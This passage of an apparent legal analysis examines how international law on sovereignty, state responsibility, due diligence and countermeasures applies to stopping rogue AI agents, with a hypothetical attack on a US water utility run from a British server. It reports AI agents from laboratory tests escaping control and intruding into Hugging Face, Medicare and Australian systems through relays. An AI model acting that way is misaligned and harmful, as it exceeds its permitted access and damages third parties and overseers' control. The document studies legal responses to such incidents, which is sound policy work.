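Microsoft, which was attacking TrickBot at the same time, did explain its authority. It obtained an order from a federal court in Virginia, partly on the ground that TrickBot's makers had infringed its copyright, and worked with companies and internet providers in other countries to take down servers there.

The American government did not publicly explain why international law allowed Cyber Command's operation. It did not claim to be taking countermeasures against Russia, plead necessity, or say that the countries where the infected computers stood had consented. It may have believed it needed no excuse, though this is a guess. In March 2020 Paul Ney, the Defense Department's general counsel, had said there was too little state practice to show that customary law generally prohibits remote operations abroad that involve neither intervention nor force.

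The operation against TrickBot is weak evidence of what customary international law permits, because a government that keeps quiet about what it did gives little sign of believing it lawful. No government appears to have protested publicly. This might suggest acceptance, but other governments may not have known which machines were affected, or may have been glad to see TrickBot disrupted.

The operation was closer to suspension than to wiping, because it changed a setting used by the malware and left the owner's files alone. A responder could suspend some AI agents similarly by changing the address the agent's program uses to reach its model. That would limit the damage, but the responder would still have to enter the server and alter a program, which the African Union considers unlawful and Slovenia might too.

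### Whose consent is enough?

The host state can prevent a breach by consenting. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, it must actually have expressed its consent, so other states cannot presume that it would have agreed if asked. The official who gives consent must also have the authority to do so. An officer at a 24-hour police contact point, for example, may lack the authority to let a foreign agency operate on the country's servers.

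A hosting company controls its machines, but it cannot consent on behalf of its government, because only the state has the right to decide who exercises police power in the country. Under a limited exception in Article 32 of the Convention on Cybercrime, investigators in one member country may access data stored in another if they obtain the voluntary consent of a person with lawful authority to disclose it. States had to agree to this exception by treaty, and it covers access to data, not halting a program.

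The company's agreement is still useful. If its own staff suspend the agent because State C's agency asked them to, no foreign official has entered the server and there is probably no breach. If the company instead gives the agency a login, the access is no longer unauthorised in the ordinary sense. A state that objects only to unauthorised access might accept this, but one that regards the agency's work as law enforcement might not.

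States already give this kind of permission for defensive work. US Cyber Command sends teams abroad at other governments' invitation to search for intruders on their networks. When Sekoia offered to clean PlugX from infected computers, it let each country's authorities decide whether to allow it there. Both arrangements give officials time to consider the request, but State B would not have that time in the water utility case.

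States could settle the question by agreement before an emergency, as some have done for boarding ships. Under a 2004 agreement between the United States and Liberia, either country can ask to board a ship flying the other's flag if it suspects the ship of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related material. If the other country does not reply within two hours of acknowledging the request, the requesting country may treat the boarding as authorised.

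A similar agreement for AI agents could name an official who is available at all hours and give that official an hour to object. After that, the other state's agency could suspend the process, but not delete it or search the rest of the server, and would have to hand over its logs. This would leave time to act even with only six hours. The agreement would not help if the agent moved to a country outside it.

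No published agreement appears to give such consent for rogue AI agents. The United Nations adopted a convention against cybercrime in 2024, but it isn't designed for this purpose. Its article on sovereignty expressly denies member states any right to carry out functions in another country that the other country's law reserves for its own authorities. Slovenia's paper notes that the convention had not yet entered into force.

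For now, the American government would have to ask the British government for consent to disable an agent on a server in Britain. If Britain consented, it could not complain that the United States had violated its sovereignty, but its consent would not automatically protect the American official from the Computer Misuse Act. Britain would also need a power under its own law to authorise the entry. Alternatively, British officials could get the hosting company to suspend the agent.

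## Is a state responsible for what an AI agent does?

If Britain refused consent, the United States would need another legal justification for entering the British server. It could try to justify the entry as a countermeasure, but countermeasures are allowed only against a state that has itself broken international law. An attack coming from a state's territory does not prove that the state has done so. Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act only when conduct that legally counts as its own breaches an obligation it owes. The actions of a private company's agent will rarely count as a state's own conduct.

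### Tracing an agent, assigning its acts and naming a culprit

People use the word "attribution" for several different tasks. Security engineers use it to mean tracing an agent to a server and then to an operator. International lawyers use it to mean deciding whether the operator's conduct is legally a state's. Foreign ministers may use it to mean publicly naming the culprit, which is a political choice. OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the intrusion to an American company when they compared their evidence in July, but that did not make it an act of the United States. A government may also be certain that another state attacked it and not say so publicly, perhaps to protect its sources.

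Investigators and governments had to work out who was responsible for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. It also describes the evidence in an American indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers, which included code from the same group's earlier attacks and infrastructure that overlapped with that used in a break-in at the World Anti-Doping Agency. Once investigators had connected the program to those officers, the legal question of state responsibility was easy, because a military intelligence service is part of the state. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack.

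An AI agent may leave less evidence of this kind, since it can write new tools for each target instead of reusing old ones. The server it attacks from is also weak evidence of who is behind the attack, especially if the server is rented. Malik and colleagues cite the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, whose experts thought that even an operation launched from a government's own infrastructure usually can't be attributed to that government on that basis alone.

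### When conduct counts as a state's

The International Law Commission set out eight rules for attributing conduct to a state, five of which matter most here. Unless a state has agreed otherwise, it is responsible only for conduct that at least one of the eight rules covers.

Article 4 makes a state responsible for its organs, meaning every part of its government, from the cabinet to a town council. A state can't escape responsibility by dividing itself into separate legal entities or by pointing to its constitution. In 1999 the International Court of Justice told the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, although the decision lay with the governor of Arizona. The state is also responsible when an organ acts commercially.

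Article 5 also makes a state responsible for the conduct of bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. The state is responsible only for what they do in that role. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible when a state organ or one of these bodies, acting in its official capacity, exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

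A state is not normally responsible for private conduct. Article 8 makes an exception for people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 makes another for conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, but it held that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and decided that it should continue. The Commission's commentary requires more than approval, so a government that merely welcomed the results of a hack would not have adopted the hack as its own.

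### How much control is enough?

The leading case on "control" under Article 8 is the court's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had helped choose their targets and plan their operations. The court held that this did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own support for the rebels.

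In the *Tadić* case in 1999, the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test, under which a state could be responsible for an organised armed group if it had "overall control" of the group, even if it had not directed each operation. The International Court of Justice declined to follow this test in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army money and weapons, but the court required control over the particular operation, the massacre at Srebrenica, and did not find that Serbia had it. The court held that Serbia had not committed genocide, but had violated its duties to prevent it and to cooperate with the tribunal (Palassis, 2017).

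A dissent from the judgment of the International Court of Justice (2007) argued that the effective control test was unsuitable for international crimes. The test does allow a state to supply a group with almost everything and avoid responsibility by leaving the final decisions to others. The looser test also has a drawback, because it would hold states responsible for violence that they funded but did not choose. Effective control remains the court's test, and a government planning to respond to an AI agent should expect judges to apply it.

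Article 8 concerns a state's control over people, so it does not address how well an operator controls its software. If a laboratory directed every step its agent took but its government knew nothing about the project, the agent's conduct would not be attributed to the government.

### Four agents

The table applies these rules to four agents, each of which has broken into a foreign computer.

| Who runs the agent | Is its conduct a state's? | What could change the answer |
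|---|---|---|
| A military command whose agent exceeds its orders | Yes, under Articles 4 and 7 | Very little while the command is acting officially |
| A government testing institute | Yes, if the institute is part of the government | The institute is legally separate and exercises no governmental authority |
| A private laboratory | Normally no | The state instructed or effectively controlled the laboratory, or later adopted the conduct |
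| Nobody who can be found | No state can be shown to be responsible | Evidence connecting the launch to a state |

**The military agent.** Schmitt argues that autonomy can make an operation harder to trace but not harder to attribute legally. When a military unit uses an autonomous program, its state is responsible for the operation whether or not the unit could have foreseen the consequences. Malik and colleagues agree, and warn against using Article 8 because the effective control test would make a simple case difficult.

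Boutin argues instead, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, that the law attributes only human conduct to states. An operator who formally supervises an AI system, but has no real chance to influence it, may have done nothing that a court could attribute to the state. Boutin usually finds the human conduct higher up, in the decision to adopt or activate the system, so she too would hold the state responsible for the agents that armies might use today.

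The disagreement matters more when an agent is so independent that its actions are only faintly connected to anyone's decision. Boutin considers treating such an agent as if it were acting under the state's control, but dislikes the implication that software can be a legal actor. It is simpler to hold the state responsible because the command, which is a state organ, launched the agent and kept it running. A state is responsible for a soldier who disobeys orders, and it should not avoid responsibility by using a program in the soldier's place.

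Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its tests are acts of the British state, even though research is not an especially governmental activity. If one of its agents escaped a test network and entered a French hospital's computers, the intrusion would still be an act of the British state, even if staff had told the agent to stay inside the network.

Another country might give the same work to an independent foundation. The foundation's tests would count as the state's acts only if the law had given it governmental authority or the state had directed the work. If the same test caused the same accident in both countries, therefore, only one state might be responsible for the intrusion.

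OpenAI is not part of the American government, and no published evidence shows that officials directed the tests that led to the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions. On the known facts, neither intrusion was an act of the United States. The government regulates OpenAI and buys its products, but that is a much weaker connection than the one it had with the contras. Holding a state responsible on that basis would also be impractical, because governments would then answer for every mistake made by every company they license.

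By contrast, an operation under the August programme against foreign criminals is probably an American act, because American officials approve each company's operation beforehand. Responsibility is less clear if a company's agent goes beyond the approved plan. If the company is exercising governmental authority under Article 5, the United States is responsible for the excess as well. If the company is only following instructions under Article 8, the Commission's commentary says that a state that gives lawful instructions does not take on the risk that they will be carried out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, the conduct is still attributed to the state even when the company ignores a particular instruction.

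When an AI agent's operator has lost control of it or can't be reached, the reasonable starting point is to ask who launched the agent and in what capacity. A state is still responsible for a military agent that it can no longer control. A commercial agent doesn't become a state's agent just because its owner has gone bankrupt or stopped answering.

If nobody can find the operator, the facts needed to legally attribute the agent's conduct to a state are missing. In 1987, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal required claimants to identify "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". No rule attributes an unclaimed agent's conduct to the country where its server is located. That country may have its own duties to stop the harm, but failing to meet them is a different breach from carrying out the attack.

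### Does the state have to intend the harm?

A state's intention usually doesn't affect whether it is responsible. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary, which the United Nations reprints, that intention matters only if the particular obligation requires it. The same is true of damage.

Schmitt applies this to the two rules a rogue agent is most likely to break. A breach of sovereignty requires no intent. If a state sends an autonomous program to map a foreign network only for spying, and the program unexpectedly damages the network, the state has breached sovereignty. Intervention does require intent, because it must be coercive. In Schmitt's example, a program steals vaccine research during a pandemic, and the laboratories then shut down to check their data. On his reasoning, this isn't intervention if those behind the theft never meant to delay the vaccine.

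Domestic criminal law, by contrast, assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj observes. An accident at a government institute could therefore put the state in breach of international law even if no one who works there committed a crime. Individual guilt for war crimes is also harder to establish than state responsibility. Malik and colleagues point to the *Blaškić* case, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber rejected negligence as a basis for convicting a commander. Knowing what an autonomous system can do may not be enough to convict, although the International Criminal Court's statute sets a broader standard for military commanders.

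Boutin accepts that states can be responsible without intent, but she requires a causal link between something a human did and the breach. A state could therefore argue that it isn't responsible when its agent does something nobody could have predicted. That argument is weakest if officials deployed the agent without checking that it was reliable, because Boutin thinks doing so can itself contribute to a violation. She thinks that holding states strictly liable for military AI, however careful they were, would need new rules.

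*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty clause that would make a state responsible for harm its autonomous cyber weapon causes within authorised limits. The state could avoid responsibility by showing that the weapon was under sufficient human control when deployed and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits. The paper measures human control with a weighted score based on how well the state understands, predicts, overrides and audits the weapon, and how much time it has to intervene.

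The exception would rarely help a state whose agent was authorised to attack a hospital or water system, because none of the systems the paper scored had enough human control for a wholly civilian target. However, the paper acknowledges that the weights behind those scores were its own choice. The exception is also a step backwards from Article 7, which already makes states answer for organs that exceed their instructions. Victims especially need someone to be responsible when an agent leaves its programmed limits.

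Schmitt's position is more convincing for government AI agents. He argues that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more sense it makes for that state to bear the risk, since otherwise the victim bears the risk of someone else's experiment. This doesn't help someone harmed by a private laboratory's agent, because dropping the requirement of intent makes a state's own accidents wrongful but doesn't make the state responsible for a company's accidents.

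### What counts as proof?

The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof and requires more certainty for graver accusations. In the Bosnian case, it required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, and a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation for the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent it.

The International Court of Justice's 2003 judgment in *Oil Platforms* is a closer parallel to tracing an agent. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1988, after a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf. American investigators had found other mines in the area with serial numbers matching Iranian stock. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and did not accept the American claim of self-defence. A court might find a server name or a familiar piece of code similarly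 inconclusive. The judgment came 15 years after the attack, but a government dealing with a rogue agent may have to decide within hours.

The state accused of wrongdoing often has the best evidence. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the court allowed a victim state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when it can't get direct proof because another state has exclusive control of its own territory. The court gave the victim less leeway in the Bosnian case, where Serbia submitted the records of its Supreme Defence Council with parts blacked out. The dissenting judge thought the court should have demanded complete copies or, failing that, drawn inferences more freely. A government that secretly directed a laboratory's agent would have similar records, and its victim would have little chance of seeing them within hours.

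Governments hold themselves to a lower standard of proof outside court. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a state must judge the facts for itself and act reasonably, but does not need absolute certainty. That standard is sensible in an emergency, provided the state accepts that a judge may later disagree.

Egan also denied that a state has a legal duty to reveal its evidence before it responds, and Jeremy Wright took the same position for Britain in 2018. But a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful cyber acts. This wording supports an expectation but does not clearly create a binding duty to publish. A state that keeps its evidence secret will still find it harder to persuade allies, and may lose if the dispute reaches a court.

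### Would registering agents help?

Several proposals would make operators easier to find. *How to Count AIs*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action an AI takes to a responsible human or firm, while "thick" identity separates one agent from another, which is difficult because agents can copy themselves, split and merge. The article proposes a new type of company, owned by people but run by AI systems, to provide both.

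Thin identity is more urgent than thick identity for stopping an agent, because the victim can use it to find out whom to call. Thick identity would help later, when responders need to know whether they have halted the only copy.

Blycha and colleagues would require each agent to be registered and digitally linked to a responsible legal person before it could carry out significant economic activity. They are responding partly to a problem Kolt identified in agency law. If liability depends on how much control an operator has over its agent, an operator can reduce its liability by controlling the agent less. A register would remove some of that advantage by recording in advance who set the agent's limits.

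A register works best when the agent is doing business openly. An agent that gets in through a software flaw has no reason to present its registration, and one using stolen passwords may appear to be somebody else. Digital signatures would make identifiers harder to forge, but someone could still steal the signing key. Criminals who run a downloaded model on their own machines would probably not register their agents.

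The scheme would be more useful against agents like those of July 2026, whose operator was an established company that had lost track of them. A register that let victims submit server names and account details might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner. But a listing alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI had not realized that its agents were involved either. The operator would also need a duty to search its logs within hours of an inquiry, and someone on call to do it.

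Registration would identify an agent's operator, but not any government secretly giving that operator orders. Its main legal benefit may be that a victim's government could quickly learn that an agent belongs to an ordinary company before accusing another state.

### Whose act is the attack on the water utility?

In the worked case, the hosting company probably knows which customer rents the server. If it shares its records, American investigators could identify the firm in State A well within six hours. Those records would show who is paying for the agent, but not whether State A's government had any part in it.

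If the firm is what it appears to be, the attack is not an act of State A, or of Britain, although the agent runs on a British server. The United States could truthfully say that a company in State A operates the agent, but it could not claim from that fact alone that State A had attacked the US water supply.

The answer would change if State A's cyber command were running the agent through the firm. State A would then be responsible for the intrusion even if its officers had ordered the agent to stay away from American utilities. The answer would also change if State A's government learned of the attack and told the firm to keep the agent running, because from then on the firm would be acting on the government's instructions. Silence from State A would not be enough, because the government might approve of the attack or might not have read the message at three in the morning.

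## When must the state hosting an agent stop it?

A state that had no part in an attack may still be responsible for failing to stop it. Under the international law duty of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to keep others from using its territory to harm other states. The victim doesn't have to prove that the state ran or controlled the agent. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) explains that the breach is the state's own failure to act. If nobody can find the agent's operator, this may be the victim's only claim against any state.

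### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The best-known statement of the duty comes from a case about naval mines. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's cooperation. The International Court of Justice (1949) found this unproven and never established who laid the mines, but it still held Albania responsible.

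The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, though Albania's control of the waters did not in itself prove this. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and in May its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers. The court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had needed at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. In a test on a moonless night, observers at one of Albania's lookout posts could see and hear a small ship sailing without lights. After Britain found the minefield, Albania protested about British ships in its waters but not about the mines.

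The court accepted that Albania might not have had time to notify all shipping if the mines had been laid the night before. But a lookout reported the warships at about 13:00, almost two hours before the first explosion. Albania could have warned them, and the court found that "nothing was attempted". It relied partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

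The court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the mines without permission three weeks after the explosions. A host state's failure to deal with a danger does not automatically entitle the victim to enter and remove it.

### What the duty requires

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies this principle to cyber operations in Rules 6 and 7. The duty arises when someone uses a state's territory, or computer infrastructure under its government's control, for an operation that affects another state's rights and has serious adverse consequences for the other state. If the first state knows or should know about the operation, it must take all feasible measures to end it.

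The operator doesn't have to be in the country for the duty to apply. In a statement reproduced in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, Norway considers it irrelevant whether the attacker is physically present or using the country's computers remotely. The Netherlands would ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack whether or not a state was behind it. The African Union extends the duty to attacks that only pass through a country, which would cover relays like the one OpenAI's agents used to reach Hugging Face.

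The harm must be serious but need not be physical. Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption, while the Czech Republic includes serious interference with critical infrastructure. Cutting off water to 400,000 people would clearly qualify, but reading files on a statistics website, as an agent apparently did in Australia, probably would not.

It is harder to say when a state *should* have known. Norway thinks this is more likely if the attacker used familiar, easily detected malware rather than something sophisticated and new. By that test, a host state will often have a good excuse for missing an AI agent that writes its own tools.

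Whether a measure is feasible depends on the state's resources and the time available. Under the manual, as Schmid and Erceiş quote it, a measure is feasible if it is "reasonably available and practicable", and an inadequate response is a breach if the state could have done better. An official who emails the hosting company at midnight and then waits for office hours has probably not done enough.

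Due diligence is a duty of conduct, not of result, so if State B has the server suspended, it has complied even if a copy of the agent starts up in another country. State B also has no general duty to monitor everything on its networks. Norway, Austria and the Czech Republic reject such a duty, which would require very intrusive surveillance.

States disagree about whether they must act before an attack begins. Norway sees no general duty to prevent cyber operations. Ireland would require a state to take reasonable preventive steps once it is aware of an identifiable risk that people in its jurisdiction intend potentially harmful activity. A laboratory that tells its government it will test hacking agents with their safeguards off may have created such a risk, although it could argue that it intends only a contained experiment.

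### Does an accidental intrusion count?

The duty protects the rights of states, but a private company's agent does not normally breach international law, because that law does not bind the company. One solution is to ask whether the operation would have been wrongful if the host state had carried it out.

Suppose British officials had been running the agent in the water utility case and never meant it to leave a test network. On the majority view, Britain would still have violated American sovereignty once the water controls stopped working. By the same test, Britain must act against a private firm's agent that is about to disable such controls, even if the firm intended no harm.

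The answer is different for a state that, like Britain, rejects sovereignty as a separate rule. Britain could say that an accidental intrusion violates no American right, because intervention requires coercion and the agent has not used force.

The CCDCOE, citing the manual's commentary, says the duty covers private operations with serious adverse consequences. Just Security says the duty arguably also covers harm from an agent's malfunction, but notes that states usually answer for foreseeable harm and that agents may act unpredictably. This is a strong objection to the claim that a government should have prevented an attack, but a weak one once the government knows the attack is under way, because it no longer has to predict anything.

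States also have a separate duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, whether or not the activity causing the harm is wrongful. This duty grew out of the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, a dispute over fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or at least reduce the risk. The articles cover hazardous activities that international law does not prohibit, so they seem well suited to a lawful AI test that goes wrong.

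However, the articles cover only harm with physical consequences, and it is uncertain whether the duty extends to computers. Costa Rica thinks it does, and would include non-physical harm. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) counted more than 25 states that treated due diligence as binding in cyberspace, of which only Costa Rica and Norway referred to transboundary harm.

Israel argues that environmental rules fit cyberspace badly because it is mostly private, while governments usually oversee polluting activities. This overstates the difference, since a private company owned the Trail smelter. But a government can inspect a smelter and measure its fumes, whereas it may not know that an agent is running in a rented data centre.

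### Human rights and threats that no person directs

Human rights law offers another basis for a duty to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the right to life requires states to protect people from dangerous AI, including systems that humans no longer control. Their main concern is human extinction, but part of their argument applies to smaller disasters.

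Druzin and colleagues begin with threats that no person directed. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect life against natural disasters, and the UN Human Rights Committee includes disease and environmental degradation among the threats that require action. Druzin and colleagues conclude that the duty to act depends on the danger to life, not its source. This is persuasive, since a government that must warn residents about a mudslide can hardly ignore software that threatens their water supply just because nobody intended the threat.

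There is more disagreement about how certain the danger must be. For threats to particular people, the European court has asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. Druzin and colleagues want states to act earlier, under the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing measures against grave harm. The water utility doesn't need to rely on that principle, because the danger is only six hours away.

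The utility's bigger problem is that the server is in another country. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad caused by activities originating in their territory. Britain is instead subject to the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2024 rejected a climate change case brought by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. Residents of an American town would face a similar objection if they sued Britain over a London server. Human rights law therefore gives a stronger claim to people harmed in the host state than to people harmed abroad.

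### Is due diligence binding in cyberspace?

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a list of voluntary norms. Under norm 13(c), a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for cyber operations that breach international law. Governments have disagreed ever since about whether a binding rule also exists. The table gives some of the positions that the CCDCOE has collected.

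| State or organisation | Does the duty bind in cyberspace? | What it expects of a host state |
|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Feasible measures, given its capacity and resources |
| Austria (2024) | Yes | Reasonable measures, and at a minimum informing the injured state |
| Switzerland (2021) | Yes | Closing loopholes immediately and helping to trace the incident |
| Canada (2022) | Still studying the question | Reasonable steps once it knows |
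| New Zealand (2020) | Not yet convinced | If a duty exists, reasonable steps after actual knowledge |
| Israel (2020) | No | Voluntary cooperation |
| United Kingdom (2021) | Not enough state practice | Practicable steps, as responsible behaviour |
| United States (2021) | Has not found the practice to support a general duty | Reasonable steps once another state notifies it |

Those who think the duty is binding usually start from *Corfu Channel*. They reason that if a state has exclusive authority over its territory, other states must be able to rely on it to stop attacks from there. Estonia warns that without the duty, injured states would be defenceless when they cannot prove that a state was behind an attack.

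The precedent is weaker than its fame suggests. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* notes that Albania had conceded the obligation, so the parties never argued about it. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the same court declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent others from violating international law. Britain also reasonably asks why states would call something a voluntary norm if they already considered it law. But as Canada has noted, agreeing on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding one.

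UN negotiations have not settled this question. Digital Watch reports that in the final talks of a UN working group, the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed by how little the draft text said about due diligence. The group adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, according to Meyer (2026).

The International Law Commission took up the topic the same year. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) thought it too early to take a categorical position on how the duty fits into the law of state responsibility. He also asked for more work on when a state "ought to have known" about a danger.

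A binding duty has good support, but not enough to assume that every state accepts it. In practice, much depends on which state hosts the agent. Switzerland could hardly deny a duty it has publicly accepted. If the server is in Britain and the victim is in the United States, the US government would have to accuse Britain of breaching a rule that neither country recognises. The United States could still rely on its own narrower view that a state must take reasonable steps once notified, but Britain has not accepted that view as law.

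### How notice creates knowledge

A victim of an AI agent can tell the host state what the agent is doing, whereas Britain, in the Corfu Channel case, had to prove Albania's knowledge with evidence about gunfire, lookout posts and an experiment at night. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes a 2021 report by government experts that treats a state as having knowledge if it is "aware or has been notified in good faith".

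A notice will be most useful if the host state can check it quickly and act on it. It should include:

- the server's internet address, the hosting company and, if known, the customer account
- exact times of the agent's activity, with their time zone, and log extracts
- the harm so far, the harm expected next, and when it will occur
- the action requested, such as suspending one process and preserving the server's contents
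- what the sender doesn't know, including who operates the agent and whether there are other copies
- someone who can answer questions immediately, and a time by which the sender needs a reply

The sender should also make clear in the notice that it is not accusing the host state of the attack, because officials who think they are being blamed may consult lawyers before they contact the hosting company.

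An unsupported complaint may oblige the host state only to investigate, since governments could otherwise use false reports to silence critics or shut down competitors abroad. If the complaint includes detailed logs, the host state will find it harder to justify waiting. Austria's statement gives the example of a state that traces a ransomware attack to another country and notifies that country's government. If that government rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate, Austria considers the refusal a breach.

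The UN launched a global directory of contact points for such messages in May 2024, and more than 120 countries had named contacts by October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). A listed official may have no power over a hosting company, so a government with six hours should also call the host state's police contact point and cybersecurity agency, and record when each receives the notice.

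Sometimes the host state learns of the attack before the injured state does. Albania had to warn the approaching ships, and Austria would require the host state to at least warn the injured state. Italy thinks states should share relevant information but sees no general obligation to do so. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, finds widespread support for a duty to act against ongoing attacks, but only the beginnings of a duty to notify.

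A government does not automatically know what its companies know, so OpenAI's 30-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare intrusion does not show that the United States knew and stayed silent. Mandatory incident reporting could change this. If a developer reports an imminent danger to California under the state's 2025 law, an American public authority knows about it, and the United States would find it hard to claim that it did not know.

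### State B has the server, and State A has the operator

In the water utility case, Britain (State B) is in the best position to stop the agent quickly. It doesn't need to find the operator or understand why the agent is attacking. Once notified, it could confirm the server's activity with the hosting company, press the company to suspend the account, and help the utility reach the duty judge. Albania had less than two hours to warn the British ships, so six hours is not too short for Britain's duty to apply.

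Britain might answer that it has no power to order the shutdown, because its emergency legislation covers only threats to the United Kingdom. Estonia would take a state's legal capacities into account, which favours Britain. But a state cannot normally use gaps in its own law to excuse a breach of international law, and Austria expects governments to maintain a minimum capacity to respond. The better view is that a missing power may excuse officials who could not lawfully act at the time, but it becomes a poor excuse if the government knows about the gap and leaves it open.

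State A has a duty because the firm is in its territory. The Netherlands applies due diligence to activities by people in a state's territory as well as to activities that use its networks, so State A cannot dismiss the problem just because the server is in London. It could send police to the firm's office, wake its directors and order them to halt the agent. It may also be the only state that can quickly find out whether the firm is running other copies.

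However, State A may need longer to act effectively, because the firm isn't answering and its staff may have lost control of the agent. State A also has no more right than the United States to enter the British server without permission. If it makes a serious effort to reach the firm and fails, it has probably met its duty, even if the water stops.

The United States should therefore notify both governments at once, asking Britain to have the process suspended and State A to make the firm halt the agent and disclose any copies. Neither government can excuse its own inaction by saying that the other could have helped. If one of them has a binding duty and refuses to take feasible steps, its refusal is a wrongful act, which may permit countermeasures against that state but not against the other.

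## When do countermeasures permit a state to disable the agent?

A countermeasure is an act, short of force, that would ordinarily breach international law but that an injured state may commit to make another state comply with its obligations. Breaking into a foreign server to halt an AI agent could qualify. However, a countermeasure must respond to a breach by the state it targets, and a host state that is trying to help, even slowly, usually hasn't committed one.

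Article 22 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility excuses countermeasures, and Articles 49 to 54, which the Commission's *Countermeasures* explains, limit them. Not all of these limits are settled law. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that many states objected to some of them during drafting. The United States thought customary law clearly required only necessity and proportionality.

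### Two routes to a prior breach

A state may take countermeasures only in response to a wrongful act that another state has already committed. In 1914, Portuguese soldiers at Naulilaa, a fort in Angola, killed three Germans after a misunderstanding, and German troops destroyed Portuguese posts in reply. Arbitrators held in 1928 that Germany's reprisals were unlawful, partly because Portugal had not broken international law first.

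A rogue agent can put a state in breach of international law in two ways. If a state body runs the agent, the intrusion is the state's own act. If a private firm runs it, the host state may have breached its duty of due diligence by failing to stop the agent.

A state cannot take countermeasures against a breach that it only expects. Chatham House suggests that a series of connected cyberattacks may count as one continuing breach, so the victim can respond before the next attack. If a foreign military's agent has already disabled some of a water utility's controls, the victim state can respond before the water supply fails. But it must know whose agent it is. Finland has pointed out that a state may be able to attribute an operation only after it ends, when a countermeasure can no longer stop it.

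### Why a willing but slow host state has committed no breach

Suppose the United States notifies Britain five hours before the water fails. A British official phones the hosting company within half an hour, and the company asks for a court order. Government lawyers get one, but it arrives ten minutes too late. Britain has taken the feasible steps, and due diligence does not require success. The agent belongs to a private firm, so the attack isn't Britain's act either. The United States therefore has no right to take countermeasures against Britain at any point.

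An outright refusal to act would be different, if the duty binds Britain. Silence is harder to interpret. If nobody in London replies for an hour, officials may be ignoring the message or calling the hosting company, and the United States might not find out which until it is too late to act.

The injured state could argue that the emergency changes what counts as feasible, so a state that could suspend a server in one hour breaches its duty if it takes five. This is a good argument against officials who simply waited, but it is less convincing against those who needed the time to obtain legal authority. Governments that lack emergency powers would probably resist it.

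### Only the responsible state may be the target

A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state that committed the earlier wrong. If State A's military attacks through a computer in Kenya, the victim may have a right to take countermeasures against State A. That right does not excuse entering the Kenyan computer, because Kenya has done nothing wrong and has its own right to object. This problem arises in practice when agents attack through relays, as OpenAI's did in July.

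The rule on countermeasures concerns states' legal responsibility, not who owns the equipment. According to Chatham House, a state that is legally responsible for an operation cannot protect it by running it on private machines, and a countermeasure may affect those machines. A countermeasure may also cause incidental losses to others. The International Law Commission gives the example of companies that go bankrupt because a state has suspended a trade agreement.

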